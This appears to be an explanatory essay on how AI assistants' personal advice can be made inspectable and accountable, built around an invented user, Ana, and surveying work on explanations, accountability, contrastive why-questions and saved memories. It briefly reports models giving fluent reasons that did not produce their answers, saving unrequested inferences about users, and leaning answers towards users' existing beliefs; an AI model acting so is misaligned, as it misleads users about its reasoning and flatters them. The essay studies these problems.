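# What people should be able to see when AI advises them: inspectable and accountable support for decisions, emotions, learning and memory

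## What can be inspected without opening the model

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built around a large language model, a neural network whose developers adjusted billions of numerical settings until the network predicted text well. More conventional software supplies the model with documents, web pages and stored facts about the user. People ask assistants to draft letters and look things up, but also ask whether to change jobs, how to get through a bad week and how to learn algebra. Many assistants keep notes on a person between conversations. Their advice can therefore be quite personal, and the user often has no way to tell what it is based on.

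An assistant is *inspectable* if a person can trace a particular output to the information, sources and reasons behind it. It is *accountable* if an identified party must answer for its conduct to someone who can question that party, judge it and impose consequences. Either property can exist without the other. A company could show a user everything that went into a piece of advice and still answer to nobody for it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) describes the opposite case in American product liability, under which an injured person can recover damages for a bad design without anyone asking how the manufacturer arrived at it.

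The running example is invented. Ana asks her assistant about seeking a promotion, and it advises her to wait a year and take a management course first. When it replied, it had an eight-month-old saved note that travel stresses her, recent messages it had classified as signs of low mood, her calendar, and a web article on burnout. The note, messages and calendar are part of her *personal context*, which is everything about her that the system can use. Ana sees only the advice, and she may have forgotten mentioning travel.

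### Three layers

Anyone who wants to know where the advice Ana received came from can look in three places. The *technical internals* are the model's code, its weights (the numerical settings fixed during training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing a reply). The *run record* is the stored log of the inputs and output for one response: the company's standing instructions to the model, the notes and pages the software retrieved, the calls to other programs such as the calendar, and the final text. The *user-facing explanation* is the account of the recommendation that Ana receives, in terms she can use.

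| Layer | The user | An expert auditor | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical internals | Cannot read them, even where a company publishes the weights | Can study them if the weights are public or the company grants access | Has full access and partial understanding |
| Run record | Usually sees fragments, such as a list of links | Can read it if the company kept it and hands it over | Can read it, within the company's privacy rules, for as long as the log exists |
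| User-facing explanation | Can read it | Can read it and compare it with the run record | Can read it and compare it with the run record |

The run record exists only if someone decided in advance to keep it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that a doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis at the time can still supply them when a patient sues, whereas an AI system does not automatically store anything about its decisions. Designers may have legitimate reasons not to keep a log, since deleting the data saves space and protects privacy. If they do keep one, it can be better evidence than human memory, because the system can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly.

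They had in mind systems that score loans or sort patients, which may use thousands of input variables. A chat assistant's run record is easier for users to read because much of it is in plain language. The note about travel is a sentence, and Ana could read it as easily as any engineer if the company showed it to her. However, the log shows only that the note was present when the assistant produced the advice, not whether it made any difference.

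*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the technical field, cites a 2020 study in which Bhatt and colleagues asked organisations how they used explanation methods. The organisations often used the explanations for internal troubleshooting rather than showing them to users.

### Why the internals stay closed

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three sources of opacity that people often confuse. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state conceals how its system works to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people gaming it. The second is lack of technical training, since most people cannot read code. The third is the scale of the model itself. A system that learns from data ends up with so many interacting parts that even experts cannot follow its operation step by step.

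*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) describes how that last kind of opacity arises. In older programs, the developers set the rules and weights by hand, and the program could do only what they had provided for. A deep neural network derives its own method during training, and nobody, including the developer, knows beforehand what rules it will apply to an unfamiliar case. Even some simple programs become hard to inspect once they combine the predictions of several hundred rules.

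Each source calls for a different remedy. Disclosure removes secrecy, and a course or a knowledgeable friend can make up for missing training, but neither helps much with scale. Publishing a model's weights makes them public but doesn't help Ana understand the model, because the file contains billions of numbers whose meaning researchers can only partly recover. Her run record is long and partly technical, but she can't see the travel note mainly because the company doesn't show her the record. That is a product decision, which the company can change without any advance in the science of neural networks.

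### Seeing into a tool and seeing through it

A company might leave the record out of sight for secrecy, but also because people like tools they do not have to think about. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart distinguish two nearly opposite meanings of "transparent". A system has *reflective transparency* when people can examine its workings and effects. It has *transparency-in-use* when a practised user no longer has to attend to it, as someone hammering attends to the nail rather than the hammer.

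Being able to use a device without noticing it is different from understanding how it works. The philosopher Michael Wheeler notes that a person may understand perfectly how a device works while it is broken and constantly in the way, and that a device people stop noticing as they use it may have inner workings they cannot understand. A driver using Google Maps needs the route and very little else, and it would be dangerous for the application to keep interrupting with details. The same person planning the trip at home may well want to know why the software prefers one road, and to change how it chooses. Facebook's Edgerank, the algorithm that selected which posts a user saw, ran so smoothly that users didn't notice it, and it showed them almost nothing about how it worked.

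Andrada and colleagues observed in 2021, before chat assistants were common, that highly personalised systems are often easy to use by design but closed to scrutiny. An assistant used throughout the day seems likely to be even easier to use and even harder to scrutinise. Suppose that Ana's assistant arranges her calendar each morning, reminds her of birthdays and tells her when to leave for the station. Most of this is trivial and correct, and checking it would be more trouble than the occasional mistake. Becoming good at using the assistant partly means no longer attending to it. When advice about her promotion then arrives in the same window and the same tone, she leaves it unchecked out of habit. Memory adds to the effect, because the more the system has stored, the less Ana has to type and the less she sees of what went into the answer.

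The three philosophers distinguish *basic agency*, the capacity to act, from *strong agency*, the capacity to reflect on one's projects and organise them over time. Fluent tools support basic agency, which too much information at the wrong moment can disrupt, while strong agency requires some understanding of how the tools work. The philosophers therefore do not conclude that every tool should explain itself all the time. On that reasoning, a reminder to leave for the station doesn't need an explanation of how it was produced, but advice to put off a promotion for a year should come with one, or at least with an easy way to get one.

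They also want people to be able to see how a technology changes its user, such as how years of satellite navigation change a driver's sense of direction. Ana would need a record covering months to see such a change, because the log of a single response could not show it.

### The comparison with a human adviser

Suppose Ana had gone to an older colleague instead. She would expect him to explain why she should wait, and perhaps to show her the job description or tell her who got the post last time. She would not ask for a scan of his brain. The argument is that if reasons and evidence are enough from him, they are enough from a machine, and its internals may stay opaque.

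Zerilli and colleagues put the argument in philosophical terms, using Daniel Dennett's idea that one can explain behaviour through physics, through design, or by treating the thing as an agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. In their example, Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A catalogue of her brain states would be far longer and would not help a friend who wondered why she had not come out. Judges and officials also justify their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and Zerilli and colleagues know of no case in which anyone required them to explain their neural design. The researchers consider it a double standard to ask more of an algorithm, and they think this standard rests on too flattering a picture of how well people understand their own decisions.

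Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They argue that explaining a machine's decision doesn't require tracing "the flow of bits" through it, just as explaining a person's decision doesn't require tracing signals through neurons. Legal questions are typically about whether and how a certain factor affected the outcome, and an investigator can often answer them from outside the model. For example, they can resubmit a loan application with only the applicant's race changed and see whether the answer is different, without the lender revealing its trade secrets. A human adviser can't be tested this way, because nobody can ask the colleague Ana's question again with one of his memories removed.

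An adviser can, however, invent reasons. Zerilli and colleagues accept that people do this, since they are often mistaken about their own motives and good at making up a rationale afterwards. They cite a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-groomed young applicant than to a dishevelled one. They think this favours the machine, or at least doesn't count against it. But a language model can also give fluent reasons that had nothing to do with its advice, and in experiments models have left out what changed their answers. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the output. Ana might read that a management course would strengthen her application, which may be true, when the deciding factor was the old note about travel.

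Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that hidden reasoning in AI matters even if machines are as transparent as people, because what is hidden differs. The hidden part of human reasoning evolved slowly, in similar environments, and is much the same from one person to the next. AI systems change fast, are built from different data and pursue different goals, so the same amount of stated reasoning gives less assurance. One of Hill's examples is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which will persuade only readers who already fear such an outcome. The other is more immediate. An algorithm may discriminate in ways that no human prejudice would have suggested and that are harder to detect.

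The nearer version fits Ana's case. Her colleague may be envious or may not want to lose her from his team, but she has met people like that before and can allow for it. She has no such experience with a program that might count a remark about travel against a job that involves no travel, and the next version of the model may go wrong in a different way.

Still, Hill's objection shows only that Ana needs something to check the stated reasons against, not that she needs the weights, which she could not use. The run record and tests from outside are the obvious candidates. Zerilli himself sets a similar condition in a later paper. He argues that an explanation in terms of reasons will often suffice, provided that it can track the system's behaviour, but he allows that some cases call for something deeper. A software fault would be one. If the assistant had pulled in a note from a stranger's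 account, the note would appear in the log, but an engineer would still have to examine the code to find out how it got there.

### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on after-the-fact explanations of black boxes when the stakes are high, because this is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. She says developers should instead build models that are interpretable from the start, such as a scorecard whose points a person can add up. *Interpretable Machine Learning* states her proposal as a rule that anyone who deploys a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives should first prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

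This conflicts with the proposal of Doshi-Velez and colleagues to leave the black box alone and attach a separate explanation system to it. For an input *x*, the black box gives a prediction *ŷ*, and the explanation system supplies a readable rule that gives its own prediction *ỹ* from the same input. The explanation is locally faithful if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree at *x* and still agree when *x* changes slightly. A regulator can then measure how often the explanations hold and identify the cases in which they fail. Rudin's warning applies to those failures. A person whose case is among them receives a false account of a decision about her own life, even if the explanations are accurate on average.

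How restrictive Rudin's rule would be depends on how often an interpretable model performs as well as an opaque one. Zerilli and colleagues say that deep networks tend to outperform more inspectable methods, and they fear that strict demands for inspectability would keep the networks out of the fields with the most to gain. But if a deep network does perform better on a given task, Rudin's rule permits it. The dispute is therefore largely empirical and has to be settled task by task.

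Her examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, where the question is usually fixed and the answer can be checked against an outcome. Nobody has a model with readable rules that can hold an open conversation about a career, so a company could probably meet the burden of proof for Ana's assistant as a whole. It is less clear that the company could meet it for each part of the assistant. Rating a message for low mood, for example, is a narrow task, and a simple model with visible rules might do it nearly as well as an opaque one.

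### Who has to answer

Seeing why the assistant gave its advice would not by itself give Ana anyone to hold responsible. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability narrowly enough to test whether a given official or agency in the European Union is subject to it at all. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

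The forum has to be a specific person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences need not be formal, but some consequence must be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely providing information. Bovens avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot impose one and still obtain redress for people, and because a forum may also reward. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because an organisation can publish everything without any particular forum examining it.

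Suppose Ana's assistant had a button marked "Why this advice?". Pressing it would give her an explanation, perhaps a good one, but the assistant would still not be an actor in Bovens's sense, because his actors are people and organisations. It cannot pay a fine or lose its post. The company that runs it can be an actor, and so can Ana's employer if the employer supplied the tool. Ana is a weak forum, because she can question the assistant without obliging anyone at the company to reply, and the only consequence she can impose is to stop using it. A court or regulator has more power, to the extent that the law gives her a way to reach one.

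Such a forum needs facts before it can judge. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who says accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility." In Ana's case, the facts would be what the software retrieved, when, and under what instructions. If the company being judged has deleted the run record, the forum is left with only an explanation from that company's product. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that when records are missing, courts sometimes draw inferences against the side that could have supplied the information, and sometimes hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping.

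## What an explanation to the user must contain

A run record could give a court the facts, but Ana would not want to read one to find out why she should put off a promotion. An explanation has to pick out the parts that matter to her, which depend on what she has to do with the advice. She has to understand what the assistant recommends and why, and then decide whether to rely on it. If the assistant used something false or out of date, she needs to be able to correct it and get new advice. If she thinks the company is at fault, she needs to be able to challenge the advice and have someone with the power to change something review it.

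### The eight elements

An explanation that supports all four tasks has eight elements. If any of them is missing, at least one task fails.

1. The personal information used. Without it, Ana cannot correct anything, because she has no reason to go looking for a note she has forgotten. The explanation has to name the item, since she can check "a note that travel stresses you" but not "your preferences". It should also list personal information separately, because a model may leave it out of a general account. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a language model explained film recommendations and ignored the user's viewing history whenever the prompt also contained information from the recommender system.
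2. The outside sources. Without them, she cannot decide whether to rely on the advice, because she can't tell whether a claim about burnout comes from a medical study, a company selling courses or nowhere at all.
3. The main reasons. Without them, she does not understand the advice, even if she knows everything that went into it. A full calendar could mean that she is too busy for a bigger job or that she is already doing one.
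4. The considerations against. If she reads only the case for waiting, she cannot tell how close the decision was, so she doesn't know how far to rely on it. The post may not come up again for years, for example.
5. What would change the advice. Without this, she may waste effort on correcting things that made no difference. It also helps her decide whether to rely on the advice. If she reads that the assistant would have told her to apply now for a job without travel, she can compare that with what she knows about the job. The company has to establish this by testing, for example by running her request again without the note.
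6. Confidence and known limits. These also bear on reliance. The assistant has not seen the job description, and its rating of her mood is a guess from the wording of her messages. A standing warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help, because it applies equally to every answer.
7. The system's aims and any payment. Without these, she may rely on the advice too much, and she would not know that she had grounds to challenge it. If a training provider paid for the mention of its course, every stated reason could be sound and she would still be wrong about why the assistant chose that course.
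8. How to correct it and who answers. Without this, correction and challenge both fail, however much she understands. She needs a way to edit the note, and the name of a person or office that will review a complaint.

The fourth element is less obvious, because people usually ask an adviser for a recommendation, not a debate. An explanation that argues for its own conclusion can discourage people from thinking about the question, a risk that *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for explanations that contain the model's verdict. The researchers therefore had their models list features to look for in a text and leave the judgement to the reader. Ana's assistant can hardly withhold a recommendation she asked for, but it can also suggest things to check, such as how much travel the post involves.

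The seventh depends on a distinction that *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) takes from the researchers Biran and Cotton. An *explanation* describes how a system generated a recommendation, while a *justification* describes why the item may appeal to the user. The study used model-written explanations to steer people towards sustainable options. Many people might welcome that aim, but they can take it into account only if they know about it.

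A model can't be relied on to provide correct information about who paid for what, or how the complaints procedure works, unless its instructions include that information, so the company has to supply the last two elements itself.

### How the published lists compare

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out six types of explanation in *What goes into an explanation?* A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in non-technical language. A responsibility explanation covers who developed and manages the system, and who to contact for a human review. A data explanation covers what data the system used in the decision and how. The other three cover fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact on the individual and society. Each type can describe the organisation's procedures (*process-based*) or the particular result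 (*outcome-based*). The ICO accepts that a person may not need all six.

The ICO's guidance comes close to the list above on personal data and on who answers. It leaves out payment and considerations against the result, and it mentions what would have changed the outcome only as something an organisation might include when explaining fairness or impact. These gaps are probably there because the ICO was thinking of organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, such as whether to lend them money. Unlike an applicant whom a bank has turned down, Ana has to decide whether to follow the advice. The guidance also dates from May 2020, according to the AI Standards Hub's workbook on it, before most chat assistants existed. In its introduction to the guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the ICO says it put the text under review after a new data law in June 2025.

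However, the ICO includes fairness, which the eight elements leave out. If the assistant tends to tell women to wait and men to apply, Ana's own case won't show it. Someone has to compare the advice given to many users, or run the same request with only the user's sex changed. The company or an auditor could publish the results once, and individual explanations could link to them.

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, take a different approach. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets four conditions:

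- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system reached its output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Because these are tests of quality, they specify almost none of what an explanation must contain. An assistant could pass them with one accurate, readable sentence that never mentioned Ana's saved notes. They also don't cover accountability, which NIST treats as a separate property of AI systems. But the tests for accuracy and understanding apply to each of the eight elements, because a false or unreadable statement about payment is no better than none. The principle about limits requires more than disclosure. In NIST's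 example, a program that identifies birds receives a picture of an apple and replies that it can't find a bird. By the same principle, Ana's assistant might decline to advise her until it had seen the job description.

A standard from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products for consumers, comes closest to the eight elements, although it covers only financial products that use AI. The third of its nine principles, *Transparency and Accountability*, requires a specific recommendation to come with its main basis or data sources, its material limitations and at least one alternative. The standard also requires the main reasoning, an indication of confidence or of how current the data are, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A general disclaimer such as "this is not investment advice" doesn't satisfy the standard.

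Consumer Reports lists what a product must tell the user when it makes a recommendation, but the list leaves out how to correct the data and whom to ask for a review. The product must state the conditions under which the recommendation may not apply, which is close to stating what would change the advice.

| Element | ICO | NIST | Consumer Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information used | Yes | No | Yes, as part of the data sources |
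| Outside sources | Yes | Only as unspecified "evidence" | Yes, with links or citations |
| Main reasons | Yes | Yes, of any kind | Yes |
| Considerations against | No | No | Partly, through risks and an alternative |
| What would change the advice | Partly, as a suggestion | No | Partly, as conditions |
| Confidence and limits | Yes, mostly for the system as a whole | Yes | Yes |
| Aims and payment | No | No | Yes, for payment and conflicts of interest |
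| Correction and who answers | Yes, through human review | No | Not with the recommendation |

### Why this rather than that

The third element, the main reasons, leaves open which reasons count as main. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller found that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't name the alternative. A *contrastive* explanation identifies the difference between the event, called the *fact*, and the alternative, called the *foil*.

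In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the person expected her to leave it closed, but a poor one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Ana's question has several foils too. She may want to know why she should wait rather than apply now, why a year rather than three months, or why a management course rather than a language course. The note about travel is relevant to the first question but not the third.

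A complete causal history of the advice would answer all of these questions, but it would be too long for Ana to read. It would include the whole run record, the model's weights, the texts that shaped them and the events that led her to write in. Even a short version would be a poor answer, because most causes of the advice to wait would also have been causes of advice to apply. Either piece of advice required her question, the model and a working server. Miller cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The explosion needed both a faulty seal and oxygen in the atmosphere, but people explain it by the seal because they take the oxygen for granted. He concludes that showing someone a chain of causes does not necessarily explain anything to them.

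Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, measured how much shorter an explanation becomes when the user names a foil, meaning an alternative to what the agent did. His agents choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so a program can read off their reasons. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the user asks why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, two parts remain: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. Winikoff repeated the comparison on 1,000 randomly generated plans. The median length of the contrastive explanations stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

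A language model has no such list of beliefs and preferences, so a developer cannot directly apply Winikoff's filter to Ana's assistant. His experiment with people is easier to apply. Among 104 participants who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, those who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones. But when the participants compared the explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive version in two of the six scenarios and the full version in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation said why the robot had used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suggests that the participants may never have expected the robot to toss the pancake.

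The assistant therefore has to find the right foil. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested how people do this with 200 participants and 15 short stories. The foils people chose correlated strongly (0.82) with what others thought could have happened instead, once they knew what did happen. Language models did less well. GPT-5.2 picked the most common human choice in 10 of the 15 stories and Llama-3.1-70B in 12, while two smaller models managed five and six. None of the models' choices depended reliably on what the same model said could have happened instead. Newer models may do better, but stating the foil, as Besch and Gerstenberg suggest, takes little effort. If the explanation begins "wait a year rather than apply now", Ana can see whether it answers her question and ask a different one if it doesn't.

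Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber don't think all why-questions are contrastive. In their view, some people ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and these people need an unbroken chain of causes. If Ana is curious in this way, she may want much more than the difference between waiting and applying, but she can ask for more.

### How much to explain, and when

An explanation with all eight elements is long. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, who gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. They drew three rules from their work: be sound, be complete and don't overwhelm. The last rule conflicts with the other two if everything has to appear at once. The usual solution is *layering*, in which the user sees a line or two first and can open the rest. The ICO recommends this in *Consider how to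 build and present your explanation*, with the most relevant types of explanation at the top.

It is difficult to choose what an explanation should put first. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested different orders for the parts of a recommendation's explanation. Participants answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed their past profile, compared with 64 to 73% for the three other orders. The questions tested whether people understood the explanation, not whether they could judge the advice well. A personalised order could also push an unwelcome fact to the bottom, so some items should have a fixed place.

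Consumer Reports requires the main elements to appear with the recommendation, not only after a follow-up question. This makes sense for anything the user has no reason to suspect. Ana may well ask for more sources, but she won't ask about a note she has forgotten or a payment she has never heard of. The first layer should therefore contain the foil, the personal information that determined the advice, what would change the advice, and any payment. The other elements can appear after a tap, as long as the first layer shows where to find them.

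Many suggestions need less than this. Phillips and colleagues say that some AI systems may not require an explanation. Their example is a tornado warning, which tells people to act but gives almost no reasons because speed matters more. Miller warns that a system that explains every decision unprompted will become distracting as users learn how it behaves. Consumer Reports asks for more detail when an action has higher stakes or is harder to reverse.

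On that basis, a restaurant suggestion might need only half a line ("near your next meeting"), plus a label if the restaurant paid for it. Even a low-stakes suggestion deserves a fuller explanation when it relies on a sensitive inference or when someone paid for it. Suppose the assistant recommends a comedy because it has rated Ana's messages as low in mood. A bad film would waste two hours of her time, but she might care a great deal that the system is rating her mood.

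The assistant will sometimes misjudge which suggestions are trivial, so even the smallest should have a "why?" link. The company then has to keep a run record for every suggestion, which somewhat reduces privacy. More explanation is not always better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised 28 people's confidence in their predictions of a model's answers from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

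### Two explanations for Ana

The first of these two invented explanations is vague:

> This suggestion reflects your preferences, your recent activity and trusted sources. Taking time to build your skills can help you grow with confidence and avoid burnout. AI can make mistakes, so it's worth checking important information.

The second has a short first layer and a longer one that Ana can open:

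> The assistant suggests waiting a year rather than applying now, mainly because of an eight-month-old note that travel stresses you. If the new post involves little travel, it suggests applying now. Nobody paid for this suggestion.
>
> *More detail*
>
> - The assistant also used your calendar, which is full until spring, and recent messages that it rated as low in mood. Without the mood rating, the advice was the same.
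> - Its one source was a web article on burnout (link), which covers office workers in general and not your employer.
> - It suggested a course because none of your saved notes mentions experience of managing people.
> - There are two reasons not to wait. The post may not be open next year, and you could take the course after a promotion.
> - The assistant has not seen the job description and does not know how much travel the post involves.
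> - The company instructs the assistant to be cautious in advice about work.
> - You can correct this advice by editing or deleting the travel note (link) and asking again. You can also complain to the company's review team (link), which replies within 14 days.

| Element | Vague explanation | Adequate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information used | Fails: names categories, with no item she could check | Meets it |
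| Outside sources | Fails: "trusted", with no link | Meets it |
| Main reasons | Partly: the reasons would suit almost anyone and do not address applying now | Meets it, with the foil stated |
| Considerations against | Missing | Meets it |
| What would change the advice | Missing | Meets it |
| Confidence and limits | Fails: the warning fits any answer | Meets it in words, without a probability |
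| Aims and payment | Missing | Meets it, but Ana cannot verify it herself |
| Correction and who answers | Missing | Meets it, although the reviewers work for the company |

Even if every sentence of the vague explanation were true and Ana understood all of it, she would still not know that travel had anything to do with the advice. The adequate version could be false, since a model can produce specific statements as easily as general ones, but she would have a better chance of finding out. She could open the note, read the article, or delete the note and ask again to see whether the advice changes.

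## Showing which personal information was used

An explanation can name the travel note only if the company can tell that the note was used in the answer. To judge the note, Ana also needs to be able to find out where it came from. Her words went through several steps between her original remark and the advice to wait, and each step can change the wording or break the link to what she typed.

### From a remark to a recommendation

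Suppose that eight months ago Ana asked the assistant to move some meetings and mentioned that three trips in one month had worn her out.

The first step is extraction, in which the assistant picks out a detail to keep, either because the user asks or because it rates the detail as useful for later. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's ChatGPT as an example of a system that does this at each turn of the conversation, and Anthropic's Claude as one that does it when a session ends. The saved text may stay close to what Ana wrote ("was tired after three trips in a month") or go beyond it ("travel stresses her").

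The assistant then stores the detail, either as an entry in a list or as part of a summary that it rewrites as new conversations come in. The stored detail may lose its context, as when "travel stresses her" leaves out that Ana was talking about one bad month.

When she asks a new question, the software decides which stored items to retrieve. It can search for items whose meaning resembles the question, or it can take everything. Pulipaka and colleagues say that instructions people have extracted from the major assistants suggest they commonly use the second method, adding a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation.

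Finally, the software gives the model the selected memories. Pulipaka and colleagues write the simplest case as *p* = *M* ‖ *q*, where *p* is the prompt, *M* is the set of stored statements about the user, *q* is the new question and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. The model produces its reply from this combined text, which includes both the travel note and the question about the promotion. Nothing in the text shows which sentences the reply will depend on.

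"Used" can therefore mean that the assistant stored the note, retrieved it, included it in the model's input or gave different advice because of it. A run record can show whether the first three happened, but the last can only be established by a test. If the software adds every memory to every conversation, the record will accurately list all of them for every answer, but Ana will learn almost nothing from it about this particular answer.

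Personal context can also affect an answer indirectly, by changing what the assistant searches for. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use remembered details to improve a web search, such as by adding someone's dietary preferences to a restaurant search. Similarly, the travel note could have led Ana's assistant to search for burnout. She would then see an article that looked like independent support for the advice, although the assistant had found it because of the note.

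### What the user said and what the system inferred

Ana would need to correct "was tired after three trips" only if she never said it, but "travel stresses her" may be wrong even though she said everything that led to it.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes this as two hops. The first hop extracts facts that the user stated. The second combines those facts with general knowledge to infer things the user did not state. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her job, her health or her relationship with her manager, but a model can make a plausible guess at all three.

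To find out how people react to such guesses, the researchers built a tool called the Reflective Layer. It extracts factual observations from a person's exported ChatGPT history and generates inferences from them. Each inference has a confidence score, an estimate of how sensitive it is, and links to the observations and messages it is based on.

Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored the inferences that the tool drew from their histories. The inferences fell into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Each participant chose one inference from each category, and the tool added the most sensitive one left in that category. One participant had only one inference about relationships, so the study has 215 ratings rather than 216.

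The participants were more curious than upset. They rated their comfort at about 4 out of 5 on average, and 77% of the inferences as accurate. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.17 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising. One woman was startled by the inference that she might be socially isolated, because she had not expected that anyone could work that out from her conversations.

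Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not useful for the system to have. Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the tool took a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted in and treated it as a fact about the participant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request, and the participant objected that the system treats something mentioned once as "a large core memory".

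Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences and restrict the use of some correct ones. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using the inferences to improve conversations (3.75), but much less comfortable with advertisers (2.58) or outside tools that act on the user's behalf (2.34) using them. To decide what to do, they used the links to the original messages, which let them check whether the tool had misread a real message or made something up.

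These numbers are for inferences made by the Reflective Layer, and ChatGPT may draw different ones or none. The participants were Americans who knew AI well. They rated inferences that they or the tool had selected, so the percentages would probably differ for inferences picked at random. The study is better evidence of what kinds of objections people have than of how often they have them.

### What ChatGPT has saved about people

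Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined memories that ChatGPT had saved. They recruited 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it for research. The files from 65 of these users contained a total of 2,050 saved memories.

The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "store" or "note that". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%, and ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. The search could have missed requests in unusual wording, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates, followed a direct command.

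Dash and colleagues point out that OpenAI's documentation says ChatGPT may save useful details without the user asking. The documentation also told users that they were "in control of what ChatGPT remembers", but people cannot have much control over notes they don't know about.

According to Dash and colleagues, 52% of the memories contained psychological information, which covers desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs and other mental states. One entry recorded that a user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions, and another that a user had been feeling lonely. Most of the psychological entries were less intimate, and 73% recorded a desire, which includes ordinary preferences and goals. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks, but the researchers found health information in the memories of 35% of the participants.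 This finding is less certain because GPT-4o did the labelling and agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on what counted as personal or sensitive data.

The study's third main figure is that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said. This is the average share of words in a memory that also appeared in the user's history, so it doesn't measure how many memories were true. That history included earlier memories, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it, the figure was 47%.

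A saved memory can also repeat a user's words but change their meaning. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing a present for someone else.

In a second, more informative check, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were probably unfair, since GPT-4o could not see users' uploaded files. Even so, perhaps a fifth of the memories went beyond what the user had said. On this evidence, ChatGPT's saved list contained some conclusions from the second hop, although Monteiro and colleagues equate memories with the first. Ana therefore can't tell from the label "memory" whether she said something herself.

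### Memories in the wrong place

A memory can be true but irrelevant to the question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes three cases. An assistant should ignore a person's taste for Sichuan food when they ask about the weather. It may consider that taste when they order dinner, but if they are vegetarian, it should suggest only vegetarian dishes. The travel note could belong in any of these cases, depending on how much travel Ana's new job would require. Her assistant can't tell which, because it hasn't seen the job description.

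Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 questions that came with irrelevant memories from other parts of the user's life. Those memories distorted the median model's answers 53% of the time. In another 200 cases, the memories included the user's beliefs or identity and the question called for a neutral answer. The median model failed in 97% of these cases by leaning towards what the user already believed.

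Failures are probably much rarer in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately built a hard test. They used software to search for combinations of memories and questions that made several models fail, then tested those combinations on other models and kept the strongest. Developers have also released newer models since. But models from different companies failed, so the problem isn't limited to one product.

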